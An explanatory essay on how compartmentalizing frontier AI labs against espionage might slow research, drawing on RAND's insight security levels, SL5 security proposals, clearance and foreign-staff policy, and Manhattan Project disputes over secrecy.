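# What compartmentalizing a frontier AI lab costs in research speed

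## What compartmentalization is and why it might slow research

Compartmentalization means dividing an organization's information into parts and letting each person see only the parts assigned to them. Intelligence services and weapons programmes rely on it. Since about 2024, some analysts have urged frontier AI labs to adopt it. These are the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for "rigid information siloing" of research staff, along with government vetting and guarded buildings. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, treats compartmentalization as the central principle for keeping AI research secret, but leaves each lab to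 decide which of its ideas are worth protecting this way.

Compartmentalizing a lab means hiding its ideas from some of its own staff, as well as from outsiders, so that rivals are less likely to learn them. This might slow research, because colleagues are the people most likely to improve on those ideas. Compartmentalizing could therefore either increase or reduce the lab's lead over its rivals.

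The answer depends on three quantities. The lead is how far one developer is ahead of a rival, measured in time at the leader's normal pace. The slowdown is the fraction of research speed that the leader loses to security rules. The leakage rate is the fraction of the lead that a rival gains each year from the leader's ideas, by any route. Leakage excludes ideas the rival works out independently, which also narrow the gap but which the leader's secrecy cannot prevent.

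Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab is one year ahead of a rival. At a leakage rate of 20%, it would lose about 2.4 months of that lead to the rival over the next year. Security rules that slow the lab by 10% would set it back about 1.2 months over the same year. The rules would stop only some of the leakage, so secrecy helps only if it preserves more lead than the slowdown takes away. Aschenbrenner also mentioned a 10% slowdown when he answered the objection that security would hold American labs back, and he too offered it as an illustration, not a measurement.

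### Need-to-know, clearances and secure rooms

Under the need-to-know rule, people get access to a compartment only if their current task requires the information in it, whatever their rank or trustworthiness. Many hospitals handle patients' records this way. A booking clerk sees the appointment date and the doctor's name, a pharmacist sees the prescription and the allergies, and neither sees the psychiatrist's notes, although the hospital trusts them both.

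In the US government, someone has to formally determine that a person needs specific classified information to carry out a lawful government task. The security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, calls this determination *need-to-know*. It is separate from a clearance, the official permission to see secret information that the government gives after a background investigation. ClearanceJobs, a website about cleared work, explains that a clearance makes someone eligible to see information at a given level but doesn't entitle them to see all of it. NIST defines compartmentalization as a "nonhierarchical grouping of information" that controls access more finely than ranked levels can. Compartments separate information within levels such as secret and top secret.

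Compartments are sometimes physical. A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a room or building that meets government standards for handling highly secret material. Aschenbrenner wanted all research staff at AI labs to work in SCIFs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs), each describing the protection a lab's ideas need against a stronger class of attacker, and include the SCIF standard only at the highest level.

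### Weights and insights

Model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, are one of the two main things a spy could steal from an AI lab. Anyone who copies the file can run the model immediately, without repeating the research behind it. A lab can protect the file by keeping it on a small number of servers and forbidding copies on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this rules out whole categories of attack on employees' own devices. The file is also too large to steal by photographing a screen.

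None of this makes weights easy to protect against a determined state. Aschenbrenner expected the necessary infrastructure to take years, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centres designed to guard models against advanced state attackers and argues that developers could build them today with proven technology.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Examples include the transformer, which is the design underlying most modern language models, a method for cleaning training data, and the knowledge that a promising approach does not work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

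A stolen insight benefits a rival differently from a stolen model. The RAND researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had learned of this method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on, provided it also had the chips, data and engineers to use the method.

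Some insights are training systems of tens of thousands of lines of code, which a thief would have to steal much as he would steal a file. Others fit into a few sentences but can still be major. Participants in RAND's workshop of security and AI specialists thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could escape through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

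Research insights are also harder to keep in one place than weights. The same training recipe can exist in code on a developer's machine, a design document, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story from late 2026, reported that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It also reported that much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, which are commercial services for sharing code and messages. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the weights are not in the shared one.

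A lab can protect its model weights by guarding the server that stores them, but it can protect an idea only by reducing the number of people who know it and the number of devices that hold it. Weights and ideas are not fully separable, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques that produced them.

### Outer security and internal compartments

There are two ways to keep that number down. Outer security keeps information inside an organization while letting it move freely among the people there. Examples are background checks, guards, encrypted networks and rules against working from cafés. Internal compartments add barriers between groups inside the organization. Aschenbrenner's list of measures includes both kinds, with guarded data centres and clearances alongside the siloing of researchers. A programme can have strong outer security and very few internal compartments,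 so a claim about how "secrecy" affected its research is hard to interpret without knowing which kind it used.

AI labs already have some outer security and some internal compartments. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic vets its staff strictly and that OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other Meta employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Where an organization puts its barriers matters as much as how strict they are. Meta's building is a compartment within the company, but it may feel more like outer security to the researchers inside, if they can talk freely there.

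Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an invented example to show what changes for a researcher. Dr. Chen selects training data and wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data that goes into it. In a lab with sound outer security and no compartments, she logs in to the other team's files and reads the entire recipe. A thief with any one employee's password can do the same. In a lab that practises need-to-know, she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, who sends her a summary of the part she needs. A thief who gets into her account then finds only her own team's files and that summary. The RAND researchers call this limiting the "blast radius" of a break-in.

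Under the strictest arrangement described, Dr. Chen cannot ask a colleague her question because she does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office. Two researchers on the other side prepare a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it across on removable media under a two-person rule.

How much this slows research depends on how many people are in Dr. Chen's position. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, while probably only dozens at a given lab needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough. If he was right, a lab could keep those details from most of its staff without slowing research much. But he gave no count to support the estimate, and a manager has to judge who needs an idea before anyone knows what it is useful for. Brass-Gershovich and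 colleagues note that AI researchers often have to combine insights from several domains, which makes strict separation of staff particularly hard in this field.

### Five ways compartments can slow work

Compartments can reduce research speed through at least five channels:

- Duplicated effort. Two groups solve the same problem, or repeat the same failed experiment, because neither knows what the other has done.
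- Errors that nobody outside the group can catch. A specialist two doors away might see the mistake in a minute, but she never sees the work.
- Waiting for permission. A question that would take one message takes a chain of approvals, and some people will stop asking.
- Lost chance contact. Researchers sometimes learn useful things from people they had no reason to consult, and a rule based on present need screens out exactly those conversations.
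- Harder hiring and retention. Good researchers may prefer an employer who lets them talk about their work, and vetting shrinks the pool of candidates further.

The last of these is not unique to compartmentalization, since clearances and travel restrictions, which are part of outer security, can also drive people away. The labs seem to take this problem seriously. NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract employees and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs.

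A lab can count the days its staff spend waiting for approvals, but it will have much more difficulty counting lost follow-on innovation, meaning new work that never happens because the person who would have built on an earlier result never heard of it. In published AI research, for example, one group described low-rank adaptation in 2021, an efficient way of adjusting a trained model by learning small additions to its weights. Two years later a different group combined it with a technique for storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, which cut the memory needed for the adjustment. The second group could read the first group's paper, but in a compartmentalized lab someone would first have had to decide that they needed to see it.

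The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed that strict security carries some cost, but disagreed over whether the protection was worth it. Supporters of strong measures did not generally deny that the costs were high, nor did those who stressed the costs generally deny that the measures were needed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may sound, because most of the 20 participants worked in security, only one is listed under AI research, and they gave opinions rather than measurements of lost speed.

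### How ideas leave a lab

The benefit of compartments depends on how a lab's ideas get out. There are four main routes, and barriers between teams affect some more than others.

Departing staff take their knowledge with them and may not realize that some of it is proprietary. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, emailed job offers to practically everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper, though this secondhand account is thin evidence. Compartments limit what each departing employee knows, but a rival that hires one person from each compartment can still put the pieces together.

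For years, most AI techniques spread through publication, meaning papers and conference talks, until the leading labs largely stopped publishing their advances. A lab controls publication by reviewing what staff want to release, which is part of its outer security. Compartments help only slightly, by limiting what a speaker knows and could let slip. The same is true of loose talk at conferences and parties, which the specialists in RAND's study rated among the most serious risks.

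Compartmentalization can help most against spying, meaning hacking, bribery, planted employees and hidden microphones. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. The company told Reuters, in a story NDTV carried, that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to all its staff. Need-to-know rules would have left less in those channels to find. They also limit how much an insider can take, such as the former Google employee whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. They probably do less against a microphone hidden where executives meet, because executives are the people most likely to discuss several compartments' work together. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room.

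The fourth route is studying released products, which requires no access to the lab. Outsiders can infer part of a model's design from its test scores, its answers and the time it takes to respond. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention researchers who recovered one component of the weights of OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, through the interface that ordinary customers use. In late 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), this feature gave clues to how such models work, and much of the industry adopted it. A lab can hide those steps from users or hold a product back, but walls between its teams don't limit what a customer, or a rival posing as one, can learn from the finished model.

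## What a locked-down AI lab would look like

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner sketched a lab that could keep its secrets from a hostile state. All research staff would work in SCIFs, which are secure facilities for handling classified information. They would hold clearances, take regular integrity tests, accept constant monitoring and have much less freedom to leave, and rigid siloing would limit what each of them knew. Running any code would require sign-off from several people. The data centres would be air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) and guarded and fortified like a secure military base. The lab would depend on very little outside software, and the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, or a similar body would keep trying to break in to find weaknesses. Siloing would restrict conversation between colleagues the most, and the sign-offs would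 delay every experiment.

Aschenbrenner wanted labs to start by copying companies that keep secrets well, such as quantitative trading firms, and to add the harsher measures with government help as Chinese spying intensified. He argued that this would slow research less than a sudden crackdown later. He acknowledged that he had no inside knowledge of clearances and couldn't fully describe what such security would require.

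### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2026. They held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and gathered views from 20 specialists, half of whom took part remotely. They list only one of the 20 under AI research. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

The specialists rated how easily attackers of different strengths could use 44 methods of stealing an idea, and how well various defences would work. Of these methods, 38 were already in RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. Most of the six new ones involve talking to people or watching them, such as drawing an employee into conversation, questioning a former employee, or reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

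The RAND researchers used these ratings to adjust their five insight security levels. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Strongest attackers it should stop | Barriers between teams | Expected effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | None | Minimal |
| ISL2 | One professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know | Minimal |
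| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Named compartments that software enforces | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Likely to reshape the organization |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's help | Separate buildings and staff | Likely to reshape the organization |

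A lab could choose different levels for different assets. It could guard its model weights against states while keeping its ideas at ISL2, if it thought spies were more likely to go after the weights.

ISL1 is ordinary good practice. It includes basics such as multifactor login and encrypted disks, and adds little beyond software that watches for intruders. At ISL2, staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and the lab relies on managers to enforce this. The lab also trains staff in what not to disclose and follows a set procedure when someone leaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect both levels to impose little burden and think many labs may already have reached them.

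At ISL3 the lab gives each compartment a codeword and a list of authorized people, who sign a separate non-disclosure agreement for it. Software keeps everyone else out and records what passes between compartments. Researchers can no longer use their own laptops for AI work or plug in a USB stick, and the lab restricts screenshots and copying between programs. It also screens new staff, looks for unusual behaviour on its systems and makes random checks of desks and devices. The RAND researchers expect staff to notice these constraints, but compare them to those that security-conscious defence contractors already maintain.

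Under ISL4, staff also need approval to travel abroad, must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and must submit papers and blog posts for review if these might touch on sensitive work. They can work remotely only from a few approved locations. The secure offices have no Wi-Fi, personal phones stay outside, and guards may search bags on the way out. Nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. Developers may not use AI coding assistants that send data to another company, though this would probably hinder a frontier lab less than most firms, because it can run its own models internally.

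At ISL5, anyone who works on the protected ideas has to do so on site, in buildings that meet the SCIF standard, and may have to live there or nearby. A person in one of the most sensitive compartments cannot also belong to another, and moving between them may involve a cooling-off period. The lab admits only people whom a single country has cleared, and does not routinely share the protected ideas with foreign staff. It makes no exceptions to its rules even when its systems are down. Even with these measures, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that such a lab could plausibly stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states.

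### Dr. Chen's question at each level

Dr. Chen's question about the training recipe is an example of how these rules would work in practice. The recipe produces equally capable models with much less computing power, and she needs an answer because her own team is deciding which data to prioritize.

If the lab has weak security and no compartments, she asks a colleague for the recipe on Slack. He pastes all of it, including its settings and the analysis behind it, into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she saves a copy on her laptop. She learns everything, and only two people have to act. An intruder who gets into her laptop or any of those employees' accounts also gets the recipe, which the RAND researchers value at hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing. The lab has no record of who has read it.

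At ISL1, the lab logs her messages and keeps the recipe in a central repository, but she can still read all of it. So can an intruder with any employee's password. At ISL2, she gets only a summary, through her manager and the other team's leader. An intruder in her account can read only that summary and her own team's files.

At ISL3, the recipe is kept in a compartment called ALPINE, and Dr. Chen works in another called SUMMIT. The head of ALPINE has to authorize her request. An ALPINE researcher then writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it through a channel that logs every transfer. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An intruder who controls all of SUMMIT's systems finds only the summary of the recipe, and would risk exposure by requesting material from one compartment after another.

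ISL4 requires two ALPINE members to approve the transfer of the summary, which moves between compartments on a special system that nobody can operate alone. The recipient's copy carries a unique hidden mark, so the lab can trace a leak to it. Any document she bases on the summary inherits its restrictions. An intruder with full control of every SUMMIT server cannot decrypt ALPINE's files.

At ISL5 the two teams work in separate buildings, and her request takes the strictest route. It goes through an administrative office, two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on removable media. Office staff can see where requests come from and go to, but not their technical content. No network connects the compartments, so a foreign state would have to break into each building or recruit someone inside it.

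Dr. Chen learns much the same thing at ISL2 as at ISL5, because at both levels she gets a summary and never sees the recipe. The largest loss of information therefore comes at ISL2, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as a minimal burden. If she had read the full recipe, she might have spotted a mistake in it or found a technique that her own team could use. Much of the protection also comes at ISL2, since a stolen password no longer exposes the recipe. The higher levels protect against people who can defeat the lab's software or plant someone on its staff.

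Above ISL2, the added restrictions in this example mostly cause delay. If the summary leaves out something Dr. Chen needs, she has to ask again, and at ISL5 her second question goes through the same office, researchers, officer and couriers as the first. The RAND researchers give no times for any of these steps. They also assume that she knows there is a recipe to ask about, which becomes less likely as the restrictions tighten.

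### What the experts disputed

The specialists largely agreed on what ISL1 and ISL2 should contain. They disagreed about stricter measures, but both sides generally accepted that these would substantially harm productivity, collaboration and the lab's culture. Opinions on physical security differed partly by professional background. Some people from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed and electronically shielded rooms justified their cost, while most of those from the intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against states.

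Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not measure a slowdown at any level. The specialists rated attacks and defences, and the RAND researchers themselves judged the effect of ISL3 to be "noticeable", which could mean that a lab loses 2% of its speed or 20%.

### The task force on state-proof security

RAND's earlier report on model weights had its own five security levels. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to protect against attacks by the most capable states. Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, called for a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The programme would cover staff and buildings as well as hardware and software.

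A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, started work on this in March 2025 with engineers from the labs and security specialists from government. It wants American labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on their present path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

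Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force with Philip Reiner, does not want labs simply to copy the government. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that the extreme compartmentalization of government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She also considered US clearances too slow for the industry, and doubted that leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Her objection deserves some weight because she was arguing for the strongest level of security. But she gave no figure for the lost productivity, and Aschenbrenner's 10% was hypothetical, so neither of them measured the loss of research speed.

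*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft design intended to keep labs productive. The lab's network would be air-gapped, but encrypted links could join several sites, including offices in San Francisco, so researchers would not have to move to the data centre. Within the network, isolated "weight enclaves" would hold the most sensitive models. Staff would train and fine-tune those models there, and all code would need testing and a digital signature before it could run in an enclave. A physical limit on outgoing data would make it hard to copy the weights out, even if other defences failed.

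The draft replaces government clearances with five private grades of vetting. The lowest involves basic checks, and the highest adds interviews with the employee and their references, intensive monitoring and restrictions that continue after the person leaves. Only people with the highest grade could enter the secure zones without an escort, and even they would be subject to a two-person rule. Staff could reach the network only from inside these zones, so a researcher with a lower grade would need an escort to use it. The design might therefore save researchers from relocating but still require many of them to undergo the most intrusive vetting.

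Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough against a state or the government would have to take part. They also say that a lab that wants to protect its ideas as well as its weights may need to apply more of the SCIF construction rules. Trials may clarify some of this. MATS, a research training programme, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, where researchers could time ordinary tasks under the rules.

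### Clearances and foreign staff

The wait for a clearance may be less of an obstacle than it was when Thiergart spoke. PAC's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), a progress report from the federal council that oversees vetting reform, shows that investigations in early 2026 averaged 44 days for Secret clearances and 57 for Top Secret, the fastest in more than a decade. These averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases, and the investigation is only part of the process. A new employee who waited two months to see any protected work would still lose a sixth of their first year.

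Nationality could be a bigger problem, because US clearances are generally open only to citizens. Just Security's 2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are citizens, so a clearance rule would exclude fewer than 70%. It could still exclude a large part of a lab's research staff, and the lab would lose their work entirely instead of getting it more slowly.

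Several analysts have nevertheless called for much closer government involvement. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that the country should treat AI labs as strategic national assets, although Arnold has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy. ClearanceJobs interpreted the Intelligence Authorization Act, which sets policy for US intelligence agencies, as a step towards making engineers with security clearances the gatekeepers of the most sensitive AI. It was predicting the law's effects rather than describing rules that labs already had to follow.

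Another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared four ways of getting labs to improve their security: a law, conditions on selling to the government, industry certification, and voluntary cooperation. It concluded that a law would improve security the most but impose the heaviest burden, while voluntary cooperation would improve security the least but leave companies free to choose their own practices. It suggested giving labs more access to the government's vetting programmes as one form of cooperation.

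The US government adopted a version of that idea in June 2026. In a memorandum, the president told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, which could include help with vetting staff. According to Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

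About a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department imposed a similar restriction on Anthropic. In a letter of June 12, it ordered the lab to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the order as including "foreign national Anthropic employees". Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers. The department lifted the order on June 30. The order was an export control rather than a need-to-know rule, but it barred some of Anthropic's staff from their own company's models for more than two weeks.

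Staff at other labs could face temporary restrictions whenever their company submits a new model for government review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a voluntary White House framework that reportedly includes a 30-day review. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and employees would have only limited access. A lab that uses its unreleased models for its own research could have less use of each new one for a month.

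Just Security proposes a narrower approach, based on the plans that defence contractors and chip companies already use to control foreign employees' access to restricted technology. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the strictest vetting would apply to the few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards. This would confine most of the delay to a few jobs. The approach would be harder to apply to algorithmic insights, because it is harder for a lab to count the people who could explain an idea than those who can copy a file.

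## The Manhattan Project's disputes over compartments

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of compartmentalized research. Most of its staff knew only their own part of the work. It grew out of a small uranium committee that President Roosevelt set up in October 1939, and the Army took it over in stages from the summer of 1942. It exploded its first bomb in July 1945, less than three years after a general took charge. A compartmentalized project can therefore be fast, though this doesn't prove that an open one would have been slower. Several of the project's physicists thought openness would have sped it up, and one told the Senate that compartments had delayed it by at least 18 months.

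### Groves's rule

In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers called the compartmentalization of knowledge "the very heart of security". His rule was that each person should know everything their job required and nothing more.

Groves gave two reasons for the rule. It protected secrets, since people who knew only part of the project could not give away the rest. He also believed it made the work more efficient by making his staff "stick to their knitting", because the project existed to deliver a weapon and not to satisfy anyone's curiosity. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a related demand, that scientists spend all their time on the bomb and resist lines of research with no direct use for immediate problems. If Groves was right, compartments might not have slowed the project, and might even have sped it up, because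 physicists who hear about other people's problems tend to start working on them.

The barriers between sites were strict. Robert Seidel, a historian of the Los Alamos laboratory, explains in *Here's your damned organization chart* that scientists at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Berkeley knew about their own part of the work but not about operations elsewhere. Production workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated out the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, and those at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, an artificial element that can also power a bomb. Neither group knew what the material was for.

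Groves mostly coordinated the work of the separate sites himself. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, that Groves coordinated the scientific programmes by meeting their leaders. These were mainly Arthur Compton in Chicago, Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, Harold Urey at Columbia and J. Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos. An idea could therefore move from one site to another if one of these few people noticed that it would be useful there.

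### The exception at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed the bomb. Groves wanted compartments inside it too, but Oppenheimer, its director, let his scientific staff talk to one another. In May 1943 he started a weekly colloquium at the suggestion of Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division. Seidel reports that Groves called it a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the work would better understand why they had to keep it secret. Groves allowed the colloquium to maintain morale and unity, but he forbade discussion of work at other laboratories or of production schedules.

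John Manley, a physicist at the laboratory, told the journalist Stephane Groueff (1965) that he guessed about 400 people attended the general information meetings. He remembered the meetings as a chance to bring out ideas, while smaller groups decided policy.

Los Alamos therefore combined strict outer security with few compartments among its scientists. They worked on a fenced Army post, where a physicist could hear about problems outside his own assignment. The technicians and enlisted men who worked for the scientists did not have this freedom.

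Oppenheimer had some leverage because he needed to recruit. Early plans would have made the scientists commissioned officers. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists he wanted from a radar laboratory, thought a military environment was bad for research. According to Atomic Archive, Groves and James Conant, a senior science administrator, then signed a letter promising that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. The Army never militarized it.

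Los Alamos succeeded, but no compartmentalized version of it exists for comparison. Groves allowed the colloquium for the sake of morale, so his permission isn't evidence that he thought openness would speed up the physics.

### Condon's resignation

Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist who was Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned on April 26, 1943, within six weeks of joining. He told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant "trying to do an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back". He was complaining about the barriers between Los Alamos and the other sites, whose work Los Alamos had to combine with its own. According to the encyclopedia entry *Edward Condon*, Groves had objected when Oppenheimer held a discussion with Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. Condon added that the security measures would leave him depressed and ineffective, and that he would be more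 useful at Westinghouse.

The colloquium began a few weeks later and would not have satisfied him, because Groves's conditions kept other sites' work out of it.

Condon gave a more complicated explanation 25 years later in *Edward Condon*, an interview with the historian Charles Weiner (1968). He found it hard to say which of several reasons had been decisive. They included secrecy, the lack of water, the state of the machine shops, the absence of a high school for his daughter, Groves's wish to put scientists in uniform, and pressure from Westinghouse to return to its radar work. He also recalled delays because staff could not contact suppliers themselves and had to send orders by teletype to a purchasing officer in Los Angeles.

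Condon's resignation letter is better evidence of his reasons than the interview because he wrote it at the time, although people who resign do not always list everything that bothers them. The letter is weak evidence that compartments delayed research, because the laboratory had barely started work, so he was predicting their effect.

Seidel writes that after Condon left, Oppenheimer never managed to replace him and had to rely on scientists with little administrative experience or administrators with no scientific background. Condon rejoined the wider project that August, when he began leading the theoretical section of Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley.

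### Szilard's five losses

The most detailed complaint came from Leo Szilard, a physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and worked with Enrico Fermi at Columbia and then in Chicago. On February 28, 1944, he wrote a long memorandum to prepare for a talk with Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research. *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944) lists five cases he knew of personally in which he was satisfied that compartments had considerably delayed the work.

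| What came late | What the barrier kept apart | Time lost, according to Szilard |
|---|---|---|
| The realization that separated uranium could make small bombs | Two research groups at Columbia | No figure |
| A better way to make uranium metal | Szilard and a fact known to Urey's group | From 1941 to mid-1942 |
| Theoretical work on one way of setting off a bomb | Edward Teller and the relevant information | No figure |
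| The importance of purifying plutonium | Szilard and Teller | Six months |
| The centrifuge, a machine for separating uranium | Westinghouse engineers and their own managers | No figure |

The small bomb is the most important of these. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. In 1940, Szilard and Fermi were studying how uranium splits, while Urey, at the same university, was studying how to separate out uranium-235. From that autumn, the rules stopped the two groups from exchanging ideas freely. In 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn had made a measurement relevant to whether a small bomb was possible, but the restrictions discouraged Szilard from writing it up. He believed that if Urey had known the result, they would have done the simple calculation that showed such a bomb was possible. British physicists who could discuss both subjects did realize it, and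 their government told Washington in mid-1941.

Szilard gave his estimate of the total delay to a Senate committee on December 10, 1945. *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* (Leviero, 1945), in The New York Times, reported him saying that Americans should have reached the British conclusion in the fall of 1940 and would then most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. The Associated Press reported him saying that unnecessary military secrecy had caused a delay of at least 18 months. When a senator pressed him, he said the bomb could have been ready "about the spring of 1944 according to my best guess".

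The estimate has several weaknesses. Less than a year separates the fall of 1940 from the middle of 1941, and neither press report explains how that gap grew to 18 months. An earlier discovery would also have needed funding, and Szilard himself complained that the work had too little until December 1941. Groves also didn't cause this delay, since the barrier at Columbia predated his appointment by two years. In *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of nuclear secrecy, Alex Wellerstein traces compartmentalization to the civilian science administration under Bush.

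Szilard's claim also holds up against a scientific objection. *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010), says that the crucial question in 1940 was whether uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons, and that nobody could do the experiments without enriched samples. That would mean better conversation at Columbia could not have settled the question. But the British had no enriched samples either and reached their conclusion by calculation.

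His date of spring 1944 had some support. Smyth records that Bush sent Roosevelt a report in March 1942 that expected the project to finish in 1944. But Bush made that forecast with compartments already in place, so the later delay must have had other causes as well.

### Metal, plutonium and centrifuges

The uranium metal case is more convincing. Fermi's team needed tons of very pure metal for the first reactor, and attempts to make it with calcium were failing. In 1942 Szilard persuaded a small firm, the Brush Beryllium Company, to try making the metal from uranium tetrafluoride with magnesium. The first few experiments worked, and the chemist Frank Spedding turned the method into a process that made two tons a day.

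Szilard wrote that he could have tried this method in 1941 if he had known that Urey's project had the tetrafluoride. Meanwhile, the government paid for less suitable methods. Condon told Weiner that Westinghouse made the project's first uranium metal by a process that depended on sunlight, so it laid out large trays of a uranium compound on a factory roof in New Jersey.

In this case, one group lacked a single fact that another group knew, and that fact would have prompted an experiment that later succeeded quickly. Other work was also waiting for the metal. By Szilard's account, the first reactor ran within two days of the pure materials becoming available, in December 1942. He did not estimate how much sooner the bomb would have been ready, and an earlier experimental reactor would not necessarily have sped up the Hanford plant by the same amount.

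Szilard gave a definite figure only for the plutonium delay. In January 1942, officials told him to stop talking to Teller, who had not yet received a clearance. Szilard blamed this silence for a six-month delay in realizing how important it was to purify plutonium, and he had made the same point in an earlier memo to Compton. But a missing clearance is a problem of outer security, and a laboratory with no internal compartments could have imposed the same silence. Six months lost on purification would have delayed the bomb by six months only if everything else had been waiting for purification, and Hanford's reactors were not due to start until June 1944.

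The Westinghouse engineers who knew the centrifuge's purpose could not explain it to the managers whose goodwill they needed, and the machine fell so far behind that the project practically abandoned it. Szilard was least sure about this case, and admitted that the scientists knew too little about these events to judge with confidence. Centrifuges became the standard way to enrich uranium only decades later, so their success does not show that Westinghouse could have made them work in time for the war.

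### Narrow questions

Szilard described another effect of the barriers, which Chicago staff called the "question-answer game". DuPont, which was building the Hanford reactors, asked the Chicago scientists specific questions without involving them in the whole design. If it asked for a safe distance between reactors, they made the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answered ten miles. If it had asked for a reasonable compromise between safety, materials and time, Szilard wrote, the answer would have been very different. DuPont sent blueprints, but the scientists could not tell from these alone whether the reactors would work.

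The summary Dr. Chen receives of the training recipe could mislead her in the same way. A colleague who does not know what she has to decide might answer her exact question correctly and still leave her worse informed than a short conversation would have.

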